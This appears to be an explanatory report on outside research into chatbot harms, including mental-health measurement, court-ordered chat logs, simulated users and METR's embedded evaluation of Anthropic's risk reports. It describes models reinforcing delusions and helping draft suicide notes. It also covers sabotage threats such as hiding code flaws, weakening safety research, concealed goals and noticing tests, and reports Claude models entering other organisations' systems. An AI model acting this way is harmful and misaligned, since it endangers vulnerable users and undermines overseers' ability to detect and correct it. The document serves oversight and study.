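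OpenAI wrote detailed guides to the signs of each problem, and an automated system looked for those signs in real conversations. More than 170 clinicians helped with the wider project, partly by rating the model's replies. The clinicians who rated replies agreed on whether a reply was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time.

Rare problems are hard to count because the system also flags some healthy users, as OpenAI acknowledged. Let π be the share of users who really have symptoms, s the share of those users whom the system catches, and f the share of everyone else whom it flags by mistake. The system then reports

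s·π + f·(1 − π).

If 0.05% of users have symptoms, and the system catches 80% of them but also wrongly flags 0.03% of the others, it flags about 0.07% of all users. A system that wrongly flagged 0.07% of users would produce the same figure even if nobody had symptoms. OpenAI did not publish the system's error rates with the estimate, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the flagged users had symptoms.

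Even a perfect count would not measure ChatGPT's effect. About one person in 300 worldwide has schizophrenia, so 800 million users of average health would include about 2.7 million people with the illness even if ChatGPT had never harmed anyone.

A month before these estimates, OpenAI's economists and David Deming of Harvard had published a broader study of how people use ChatGPT. Automated classifiers sorted about 1.5 million conversations by topic, so that nobody had to read them. Only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships and personal reflection, but ChatGPT was then handling about 2.5 billion messages a day, so that share amounted to nearly 50 million messages daily.

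ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users by September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). Outsiders can use MentalHealthBench, which OpenAI developed with more than 80 mental health experts, to test models but not to count users.

### Anthropic's automated summaries

Anthropic studies Claude conversations with a tool called Anthropic Insights, formerly Clio, which finds patterns without showing anyone the chats. It works in five steps:

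1. A researcher writes a question, such as "What task is the user working on?"
2. Claude reads every conversation in a sample and answers the question for each one.
3. Software turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups answers whose numbers are close together.
4. Claude writes a name and description for each group.
5. The tool drops any group with too few conversations or users, and the researcher sees the descriptions and sizes of the rest.

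Anthropic first used the tool to answer its own questions. In an early run, the most common use of Claude was developing web and mobile apps, at 10.4% of conversations, according to figures republished by the programmer Simon Willison. Anthropic says a 2026 study of its coding tool, Claude Code, covered about 400,000 sessions from 235,000 people.

In spring 2026 three outside groups wrote the questions instead, from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) explains that each group received results on about 250,000 conversations from April and May. The Stanford group found that users handed Claude consequential tasks in more than half of conversations, a larger share than earlier research had suggested. In Oxford's early results, warmth from Claude and good feeling from users tended to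 appear together, though either could have caused the other.

The contracts let Anthropic review the work for user privacy, confidential information, accuracy, and anything that would help people break its rules. Otherwise the researchers could publish what they liked, including results that embarrassed the company. Anthropic's staff removed or edited between 1.8% and 3.3% of the groups of answers in each study, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026). They also withheld all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because they strongly suspected its wording had misled Claude. The reason is plausible, but the Oxford team could not read the conversations to check it, and Anthropic made the final decision.

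Anthropic has published the results that the three groups received. Before publication, a team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results and failed.

It is harder to check whether Claude understood the conversations. The researchers tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats they could read themselves. But WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, and some questions that worked there gave misleading results on the real data. Anthropic warns researchers not to use the groups to measure how common a harm is. The tool's instructions favour descriptions that name harmful behaviour, so ordinary agreement with a user may be described as "uncritical sycophancy".

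### Twenty million conversations for the newspapers' lawyers

The New York Times and other news organisations are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. They say ChatGPT can reproduce their articles, and in May 2024 they asked for the logs of conversations that involved their content. OpenAI stores old conversations in compressed form and must unpack them before searching them, so the two sides negotiated over a sample. The news organisations proposed 1.4 billion conversations, later asked for 120 million, and then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million.

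While they negotiated, Magistrate Judge Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, ordered OpenAI to keep all the chat logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it.

The two sides then disagreed about who should search the sample. OpenAI (2025) told the court that it would find the relevant conversations and hand over only those. The newspapers themselves estimated that 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million conversations were relevant, or 0.001% to 0.006%. The rest could include intimate letters, questions about immigration status and personal finances. OpenAI also pointed out that the Times had claimed reporters' privilege over its own chat logs.

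In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million ChatGPT logs. She found that the company had not shown why removing identifying details, together with existing court orders, would fail to protect users, according to Law360. The logs were also relevant to OpenAI's claim that the Times had manipulated its evidence, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats*. In December, she declined to reconsider (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025)).

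District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the orders on 5 January 2026, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). The AI Report's *Federal Judge Orders OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* reports that he did so partly because users had submitted their conversations voluntarily. That is a weak argument about privacy, since people gave OpenAI their messages to get an answer, not to help a newspaper's lawyers. The limits on who may read the logs are a better argument. Analytics Insight's *Judge Orders OpenAI to Hand Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* reports that the newspapers receive them under a protective order with strict confidentiality rules, including an "attorneys' eyes only" restriction. These rules matter because chats can identify people even without names.

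Some critics, including Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, blamed OpenAI for having the logs at all. Kriger said in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* that a company that cared about privacy would not collect so much data. The criticism is fair only for the conversations that OpenAI chose to keep, since Wang ordered it to keep the others.

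No psychiatrist can use this sample to study delusions. However, the families suing OpenAI over delusions and suicide could ask for a sample of their own and cite Stein's ruling. They would be asking the right question, but the evidence might stay under seal, and a settlement could end the case before the question was answered.

### What the Federal Trade Commission can demand

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies to explain how they measure, test and monitor the harm that companion chatbots, which imitate friends or partners, may do to children and teenagers. The orders went to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Companies must answer, and the agency can go to court if they don't.

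The FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 as part of an investigation into possible violations of consumer protection law. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026).

A regulator with these powers can ask for studies that outsiders don't know exist. For example, if OpenAI has compared long conversations with short ones, the FTC could demand the results, including any the company preferred not to publish. But if the company hasn't made the comparison, there may be no document to hand over.

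The public may also wait a long time for the findings. The FTC sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024. A chatbot company's models would change many times in nearly four years. The law also requires the FTC to keep trade secrets out of such reports.

### Donated conversations

Moore and colleagues at Stanford studied 19 donated chat logs, a far smaller sample than any company's, but they could read the logs. They recruited some participants through an online survey between September 2025 and January 2026, and others through the Human Line Project, a support group for people emotionally harmed by chatbots. The logs held 4,761 conversations, and 81% of the chats were with GPT-4o.

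The team had another AI model, Gemini 3 Flash, label the messages, then checked a sample by hand. The model's labels matched the majority of human reviewers 77.9% of the time. It did worse on violent thoughts, one of the rarest and most serious labels. Two researchers read all 133 messages it had flagged and confirmed 82. OpenAI's count of rare symptoms could contain similar errors, but outsiders cannot read the flagged messages to correct the count.

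The team left out logs that showed no delusions, and it had no comparison group of people who chatted just as much and stayed well.

A bigger collection would help. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US non-profit, recommended in *Grounding AI Policy* (2024) that AI companies build tools for users to donate their data to researchers. Moore and colleagues go further and want companies to share anonymised records of harm with independent researchers and health authorities, along with borderline cases in which a worrying conversation led to no reported harm. These borderline cases could supply the missing comparison.

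### Transluce's simulated users

Other researchers simulate users. A team at MIT had no special access to company data, so it had chatbots play people with depression and other conditions, according to *The Chatbot-Delusion Crisis*. Transluce, a non-profit in San Francisco, did the same on a much larger scale and persuaded three developers to help make the simulation realistic.

Its evaluation, published on 31 August 2026, used 157 simulated users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. They held more than 50,000 conversations with 77 versions of AI models released between May 2024 and July 2026. Automated judges graded the replies for 14 behaviours that Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts. Half of the behaviours have well-understood effects on people in crisis, and the other half are more exploratory.

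OpenAI and Anthropic scanned their users' chats over a set period and sent Transluce anonymised patterns instead of conversations, according to Axios' *Study* (2026). Transluce used the patterns to make its simulated users talk more like real ones. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also gave Transluce special access to compare their chatbot apps with the APIs that most evaluators test.

The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of the simulated conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Newer models almost never encouraged suicide outright, but they would still help with practical tasks, such as writing a farewell note or a story about suicide that seemed to be about the user. A reply could urge the user to seek help and also supply the harmful text.

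Transluce found that the apps were not generally safer than the APIs, apart from showing banners with crisis resources. Kirgis and colleagues had found that GPT-4o behaved much worse through the API than in the app. Transluce could not repeat that comparison because GPT-4o was no longer available in ChatGPT. Transluce may therefore have overstated how badly the older models treated ordinary users, and how much models have improved since.

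Transluce published the transcripts, the judges' results and the simulated users' profiles, so anyone can dispute a grade. It also released the data on usage patterns and a template of its agreements with the three developers. This is much more than OpenAI published with its own estimates. The usage patterns still depend on the companies' analysis of chats that Transluce never saw. Because many of the simulated users were deliberately difficult cases, a 36% failure rate in the tests does not mean the model fails 36% of real users in crisis.

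### Do long conversations make delusions worse?

The answer depends partly on how common delusional conversations are and how long they last, which researchers can learn only from a random sample of real logs. OpenAI could compare its flagged users by how much they chat, but it published no such breakdown. With Anthropic Insights, an outsider could ask Claude to mark signs of delusion and have the software count the messages in each conversation. But OpenAI found signs of psychosis or mania in only 0.01% of messages. If conversations showed them at the same rate, a sample of 250,000 conversations would contain about 25 with such signs, too few to compare long conversations with short ones, and Anthropic's tool might hide groups that small. The newspapers' 20 million conversations would contain about 2,000.

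Outsiders have better evidence on whether a chatbot's replies get worse as a conversation grows, because they can run experiments on the models. In their DelusionEval tests, Moore and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the same users' messages with different amounts of earlier conversation. Its rate of delusional behaviour rose by about 4 percentage points with each additional 100 messages, even after they adjusted for how often the earlier replies had shown that behaviour. Since they controlled how much history the model saw, the length probably caused the increase.

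Another experiment had a different result. 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* reports that researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London invented a user with symptoms of psychosis and tested how five models responded. Slashdot's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User To Test Chatbot Safety* reports that the safer models, Claude and the newest GPT model, grew more cautious as the chat went on. Both results could be right. The Stanford histories were real and mostly contained GPT-4o's replies, which the newer model may have imitated, while the other study followed a single invented user, so the content of a long history may matter as much as its length.

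OpenAI reported in 2025 that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in long conversations, but that test covered requests for self-harm instructions, and OpenAI chose the conversations. Transluce's conversations averaged roughly 20 messages, so its results provide little evidence about the effect of length. One lawsuit against OpenAI describes a manic user who sent ChatGPT 1,460 messages in 48 hours, or about one every two minutes.

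That case also shows why the effect on users is so hard to establish. The conversation may have fed the mania, but people with mania often sleep little and talk a great deal, so the mania may have produced the conversation. Cause and effect are also hard to separate in the donated logs, where conversations went on for more than twice as long on average after a message that expressed romantic interest. Romance might keep people talking, or people who were already attached might both talk longer and declare their love. Doctors' reports don't establish the cause either, because many of the patients were already ill, as *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) points out.

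Following the same people for months would at least show whether the long chats or the symptoms came first. The Center for Humane Technology, a US non-profit, says clinicians lack the records for this. Anthropic's pilot could not provide them because each study used a separate random sample of conversations. Anthropic also interviews users and may combine their answers with summaries of how they use Claude (Anthropic). Repeated interviews about users' health could come closer to what clinicians need.

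The most convincing evidence would come from an experiment on real users. A company could randomly assign some users to receive extra protection, though it would be unethical to assign anyone to a chatbot that reinforces delusions. OpenAI has already added reminders to take breaks during long sessions. It could show stronger reminders to a random half of a large group and compare the two halves.

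The group would have to be enormous. Suppose 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, and the reminders prevent a tenth of those cases. With a million users in each half, OpenAI would expect 700 cases without the reminders and 630 with them. The typical random error in the difference is

√(700 + 630) ≈ 36,

so a real difference of 70 would be just under two standard errors, barely enough to detect. With 20,000 users in each half, about the size of the experiments on Facebook in 2020, OpenAI would expect 14 cases and 13. Only a company with hundreds of millions of users could run such a study on its own product, and it would need reliable measurements of users' health as well as of what they typed.

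### Who chose the question, and whether users agreed

OpenAI controlled every step of its own count. Outsiders had more say in the other arrangements.

| | Anthropic's pilot | Newspapers' lawsuit | FTC orders and subpoenas | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What did the company open? | Summaries of about 250,000 conversations per study | 20 million conversations without identifying details | Company records and written answers | Anonymised patterns of use, and special access to apps |
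| Who set the questions? | The three research groups | The newspapers, under the court's supervision | The FTC | Transluce, with clinical experts |
| Who could refuse? | Anthropic | The court; OpenAI could only object and appeal | Nobody without risking a court case | The companies, but only for the special access |
| Who controlled publication? | The researchers, after Anthropic's limited review | The court | The FTC, which must protect trade secrets | Transluce, under its agreements with the companies |
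| What followed a breach? | No public penalty | Court sanctions | Court orders and possible fines | No public penalty |

The people in the newspapers' sample had the least choice. Techdirt's *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* (2025) complained that nobody had asked or notified them. While Wang's order was in force, users could not rely on OpenAI to erase conversations they had deleted.

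Consent is less clear in the company studies. For METR's study, Anthropic took Claude Code sessions only from users who had agreed to let it use their data to improve its models. Anthropic mentions no such condition for the Claude conversations that Stanford and Oxford studied. Agreeing to help improve a product is also different from agreeing to take part in a university's research on one's feelings. The privacy protections make harm to any one user unlikely, but they do not let users choose whether to be studied.

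Research on the donated logs comes closest to having real consent, because people chose to send them for research on chatbot harm. But relatives supplied some of the logs, and the partners, parents and colleagues whom users described to the chatbot had no choice. Simulated users avoid this problem, although Transluce used patterns from the chats of people looking for help to make its simulated users more realistic.

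Asking permission also changes who is in the study. People deep in a delusion may refuse, or may volunteer eagerly to prove that their chatbot is conscious, and either would distort a count of how common delusions are. A company that includes everyone avoids this bias but overrides the wishes of those who would have refused. England's health service compromises by including patients' records in research unless they opt out. AI companies could do the same for approved research if they told users clearly, made refusal easy and released only totals. The bias could return if many people opted out, but the companies would know how many had refused.

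## METR at Anthropic: from reviewing reports to working inside

METR, the non-profit that wrote questions for one of Anthropic's studies of Claude conversations, also checks the company's arguments that the risk from its models is low. It began in 2025 by reading the company's reports and asking questions about them. By late 2026, six METR staff had Anthropic equipment, desks and access to internal systems.

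METR started as part of the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety non-profit, and took its present name in December 2023. The public could check almost nothing about its early work with developers. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes its tests of GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots or research collaborations under non-disclosure agreements. METR had no right to publish its findings and asked people not to call the work an audit.

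### The first review, October 2025

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a pilot report on "sabotage", in which a model acts on its own in ways that help cause a later catastrophe. For example, a model might deliberately do safety research badly, or hide a flaw in code for a later model to exploit. Anthropic examined nine such routes to catastrophe for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and judged the risk very low but not negligible. It argued that the models were too unreliable for long, complex tasks, could not hide their reasoning on such tasks, and probably had no stable dangerous goals.

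The public version left some passages out. METR read the complete text, and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists what else Anthropic provided:

- a draft review of the report by Anthropic's own stress-testing team;
- samples of data from earlier tests of the models' behaviour;
- the evidence behind Anthropic's decision that Opus 4 had not reached a higher danger level for autonomy;
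- answers to a checklist of assumptions on which METR's verdict would depend.

METR also interviewed key employees, asking, for example, about a "deceptive AI persona" that had appeared in early versions of the model and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. An evaluator with only black-box access would not have known to ask about the persona.

METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main objection was that Opus 4 might pursue bad goals by something like instinct, without stating them in its written reasoning, and that Anthropic's tests could miss this. METR thought this unlikely in a model this limited. It raised 23 issues in an earlier draft of its review and 12 in the final version. The number fell partly because Anthropic improved its report in response.

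### How METR judges a redaction

Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on the passages it planned to remove from its report. METR applied four criteria:

1. Scope: what kind of information did the company remove, and how much?
2. Justification: does METR agree with the reasons the company gives in public?
3. Balance: does the redaction weigh the company's legitimate interests fairly against society's interest in transparency?
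4. Materiality: does the missing text bear on any of METR's disagreements with the report?

Anthropic's evidence that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, included an estimate of how much more computing power had gone into training Opus 4. The redaction of this estimate was small and technical. The information was commercially sensitive, as Anthropic said, and publishing it could have helped competitors. But it was also important, because METR relied on it to judge what Opus 4 could do.

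METR therefore accepted the redaction but recommended that Anthropic summarise what it had removed. The published report mentions that METR saw the estimate but omits the number. METR found the other redactions reasonable and immaterial, and confirmed that the report marked every redaction.

These criteria apply only to text that a company writes into its report and then removes, so a company could avoid them by leaving an awkward fact out from the start. In its next review, METR noted that various facts Anthropic had shared in private correspondence never appeared in the report, but it did not assess whether the company should have published them.

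### The same conclusion on weaker evidence

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, from March 2026, covered Claude Opus 4.6. METR read a draft of another internal review and five passages redacted from the public version of the report, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. Anthropic attributed four of the redactions to intellectual property and one to public safety. METR accepted all five, but suggested that the safety redaction also protected Anthropic's own security and that Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside.

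Anthropic's private answers eased some of METR's concerns and added to others. Anthropic had run an automated scan for training tasks that might reward a model for seeking power. The scan had failed on 4% of the tasks, but Anthropic had then done a basic human check of those, which eased METR's concern. The company also disclosed flaws in an experiment on how well the model could complete suspicious side tasks unnoticed. The model was probably worse at this than Anthropic had reported, which was reassuring, but the flaws made METR slightly more inclined to suspect errors in the company's other experiments.

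METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It thought, however, that the model might have recognised that Anthropic was testing it, and it objected that the main evidence for limits on what the model could do on its own was a small survey of Anthropic employees. METR would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That record is fair evidence about risk, but anyone could have observed it, and it came too late to inform the release.

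In May METR reviewed Anthropic's argument about another danger, the risk that Opus 4.6 or a weaker model could cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic again relied on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR criticised the survey's size and wording, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion. It agreed only because its own tests suggested that the model was not capable of this, as did the absence of public reports that it had automated any key field.

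The report contained no specific redactions for METR to judge, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR published one review of the report as first received and another that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, and it recommended the first. Without the first review, the corrections would have hidden how weak the original argument was.

The October review examined Anthropic's claim that, as of 15 July 2026, its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by acting against human intentions. METR had agreed to it under older terms, which let Anthropic block publication or remove any passage. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that Anthropic used neither power and that discussions before publication did not change METR's conclusions.

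METR agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and doubted that the company's methods would reliably detect a higher risk. Some incidents had involved a type of misbehaviour that Anthropic had called unlikely in its report, which weakened its argument for ruling out similar types.

The redactions mattered more in 2026 than in 2025, when METR had found that they hid little of importance. The private version of the 2026 report described past examples of worrying behaviour and how Anthropic's monitoring had responded. After reading them, METR thought that a model was more likely to sabotage safety research than the public evidence suggested, and that the monitoring was weaker. It recommended that Anthropic publish four of the redacted items.

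### The November assessment and its missing evidence

On 5 November 2026, METR published two documents about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Such a speedup matters for safety because models that help build better models could make progress too fast for people to control. METR had read the private version of Anthropic's August risk report and what it called extensive other non-public data.

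METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The accompanying assessment estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the speedup to the use of AI in research, though with substantial uncertainty.

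Access to the private report exposed a gap between what Anthropic knew and what it told the public. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's private central estimate was just below 2, and that the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2 and Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.3 or 1.5.

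METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative for its own estimate. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's text. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and explain whether its findings depended on the redacted information. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

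Anthropic's stated reason for withholding the information was that it could speed up other AI developers. This is partly a commercial interest, but the public shares that interest if people fear a faster race between companies. Withholding the information also greatly limited outside scrutiny. METR writes that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure what to make of it. Other scientists could have helped interpret this evidence.

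A committee of the British House of Commons wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to ask about the basis for the redactions. On 4 December the company's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), replied that it could not provide the unredacted report or the missing information. White conceded that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing. In the letter, White did not offer to let the committee read the report in confidence, which would have protected the information from competitors.

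Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had explained in September why such gaps matter. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argued that there are no settled methods yet for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, so an evaluator's verdict is a scientific judgement that others need to be able to dispute. Cotra also argued that publishing the evidence would let companies learn from one another's safety work and help outsiders recognise an evaluator that was too friendly to the company it was evaluating.

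Cotra accepts that trade secrets and limited staff make complete openness impossible. METR's table shows readers how much information they are missing, but it does not let them check whether METR drew the right conclusion. METR has agreed with Anthropic's overall risk rating in all five rounds of review, while its objections to the evidence have mostly grown. Those objections suggest that METR reviews Anthropic's work critically. The relationship would face a harder test if METR concluded that the risk was high.

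### From a pledge to six desks

By September 2026 Anthropic had disclosed that Claude models had entered other organisations' systems, and had agreed that METR would investigate. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to slow down. He wanted each leading developer to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and committed Anthropic to doing so at once, whatever its competitors did. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them.

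Six days later Anthropic announced its first partner, the consulting firm Accenture. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, testing models and their safeguards and assessing whether the models behave as intended. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report their findings.

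METR had employee-like access by 15 October, when Anthropic announced it. Anthropic had signed the White House Accord by then, but the accord does not require access this deep. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or competitors. Anthropic therefore lets an outsider see that information and publish reasoned conclusions about it. The company wants evaluators to understand its systems nearly as well as it does.

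### What METR may see and publish

The six METR staff can use roughly the same internal tools and systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues working on the same risks. The METR staff can therefore watch a model during training and see how safeguards work in practice, whereas the earlier reviews began with a report Anthropic had already written.

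Anthropic withholds a few categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged communications, and the architecture (internal design) of its models. It says it withholds architecture because it is especially sensitive to leaks and seldom relevant to risk, and because METR also works with other developers. Staff can share highly relevant architectural details, but only with explicit internal approval.

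The contract also separates the six from the rest of METR, including colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. The worry about leaks has some basis. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its account for using public models in March, and tried to reach internal data in May through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. The May attempt failed. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information in either case, but it called both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security.

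Anthropic sorts evaluators into three levels, according to 春夏冬:

1. An evaluator with a narrow question receives only the information that Anthropic chooses, and needs its approval to publish.
2. An evaluator with broader access can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions in agreed categories, and the evaluator can tell the public whether it thinks they were justified.
3. An evaluator with employee-like access has similar publication rights.

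In October only METR was at the highest level, and Anthropic's other partners were at early stages with fewer rights. METR can publish its analysis of the company's risks, incidents and safeguards, and Anthropic cannot block it. But Anthropic makes the final decision on whether a passage falls into one of the redaction categories. METR can object publicly as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information, and it can state how much access it received.

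These terms restrict Anthropic more than those of the November assessment, which let the company remove anything non-public. The new limits therefore seem not to have applied to that assessment, although METR published it three weeks after Anthropic announced them. It is unclear whether they would have kept much of the evidence in, since Anthropic could still remove details about the speed of its research if it treats them as confidential intellectual property.

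| | Reviews of risk reports, to October 2026 | November 2026 assessment | Embedded team |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did Anthropic open? | Full reports, some internal documents and answers to questions | The private risk report and extensive internal data | Internal systems, documents and staff, with a few exclusions |
| Who set the questions? | Anthropic's reports set the subjects; METR chose what to challenge | METR, on a subject that Anthropic had opened to it | METR, about risks, incidents and safeguards |
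| Who could refuse? | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, which takes part voluntarily |
| Who controlled publication? | Anthropic held a veto over the October 2026 review | METR, but Anthropic could redact anything non-public | METR, but Anthropic can redact agreed categories |
| What followed a breach? | No public penalty | No public penalty | An enforceable contract, with no published penalties |

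### Who pays

Anthropic pays Accenture directly. Each company also expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of evaluation. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Accenture already runs Anthropic's largest deployment of Claude Code. In December 2025, Anthropic announced a joint business group with Accenture and Claude training for about 30,000 Accenture staff. A harsh finding about Claude's safety could therefore hurt Accenture's sales.

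Anthropic said in the same announcement that the money should eventually come from a pool with several contributors or from government, but that neither source exists yet. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic aims to have a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, covering funding, access and independence. Pooled money would not, however, remove Accenture's interest in selling services built on Claude.

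Anthropic is discussing a different approach with METR and other non-profits, in which the non-profits would use their own money to try out parts of embedded evaluation. METR can probably afford this, as its *Updates* records that it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

### Five conditions for embedded evaluators

On the day Anthropic announced the Accenture deal, the AI Evaluator Forum, a group that promotes standards for outside evaluation, published an open letter on how such arrangements should work. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks every leading developer to embed evaluators and sets five conditions for doing so. More than 100 people signed it, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Several signatories run evaluation organisations and one works at METR, so some have an interest in better terms for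 evaluators.

The letter also calls for such conditions to become enforced standards, and cites as an example AEF-1, a set of standard terms for outside evaluations. Transluce used AEF-1 for its mental health evaluation, and METR used it for a May 2026 report on risks at four companies. SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, has adopted it in its principles. A shared standard could spare each evaluator from negotiating alone for the right to publish. Without one, Anthropic's terms still depend on what it negotiates with each partner, so the letter's conditions are a useful check on those terms.

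To keep an evaluator independent, developers should not own or govern it, do other significant business with it, or make its payment depend on its findings. The evaluator should keep full editorial control and disclose and reduce conflicts of interest. Anthropic similarly defines independence as holding no shares in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally.

METR meets most of this condition on paper. But *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too close to the people it evaluates, and notes that an accountant could not usually audit someone they had lived with or dated. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some lab staff.

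The comparison is fair, and separating six people from their METR colleagues doesn't address friendships with Anthropic's staff. But few people have the skills to do this work, and many of them know one another. METR's disclosure helps readers allow for the problem, and its criticism, in May and October, of Anthropic's evidence makes capture less likely. Accenture clearly fails the condition because it has other business with Anthropic.

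**Several evaluators.** The letter recommends that developers embed several organisations with expertise in different risks, and let them report disagreements with one another or with company staff. Anthropic has begun to do this. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report, and Anthropic is in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

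SecureBio did its earlier pilot review of Anthropic's February report without working inside the company. It received the unredacted text and 110 pages of extra material, and Anthropic answered more than 70 follow-up questions over two months. Anthropic also kept the right to block or redact the review. The company says it eventually wants several evaluators at the highest level, but in October only METR was there.

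Having several evaluators would help only if readers could compare their results. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said at a TechCrunch event that inconsistent methods make this difficult. Solaiman added that with better software around it, a weaker model can outperform a stronger one.

Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. They should be able to speak promptly and directly to the company's board, and to publish their evidence after a redaction process with a time limit. Redactions should protect only intellectual property, sensitive customer information, privacy, security and public safety.

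Anthropic's promise not to block publication does much to achieve this, and its categories for redaction broadly resemble the letter's. But 春夏冬's detailed account of the terms mentions neither a deadline for redactions nor a direct line to the board. A delay could matter as much as a redaction, since a warning about a model in training loses much of its value once the model is on sale. Anthropic also decides what counts as confidential, which weakens the limit on what it can remove. A neutral person with access to the full text could settle disputes over confidentiality without making the information public.

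An evaluator should be protected from retaliation, such as a lawsuit or a loss of funding, for choosing a reasonable method or reaching an unflattering conclusion. METR is better protected than Accenture because its money comes from outside Anthropic, whereas Anthropic pays Accenture. But outside funding does not protect METR's access, and SE Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

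Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the bank examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks. The comparison holds for what the evaluators can observe, but a bank cannot dismiss its examiners and their agency can order it to change, whereas METR can only publish its findings. SE Gyges wrote before Anthropic released its detailed terms, and the promise not to veto publication answers part of the complaint. Expelling METR after such a public commitment would also embarrass Anthropic, but embarrassment would deter the company least when it most feared the findings. Anthropic's contract with METR is not public, so outsiders cannot tell how easily the company could end the arrangement.

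SE Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff for the job. Six people can investigate selected questions, but they cannot watch everything a company of Anthropic's size does, so they may depend on Anthropic's employees to tell them what is worth examining. The academics who worked with Meta on the 2020 election study had the same difficulty, although METR's team can search internal systems itself.

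The letter calls for access to the same systems, data, tools and offices that senior employees use for comparable risk assessments, along with private conversations with relevant staff. It allows exceptions only for sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties. Anthropic comes close to meeting these terms, but its exclusions for legal material and model architecture go further than the letter allows.

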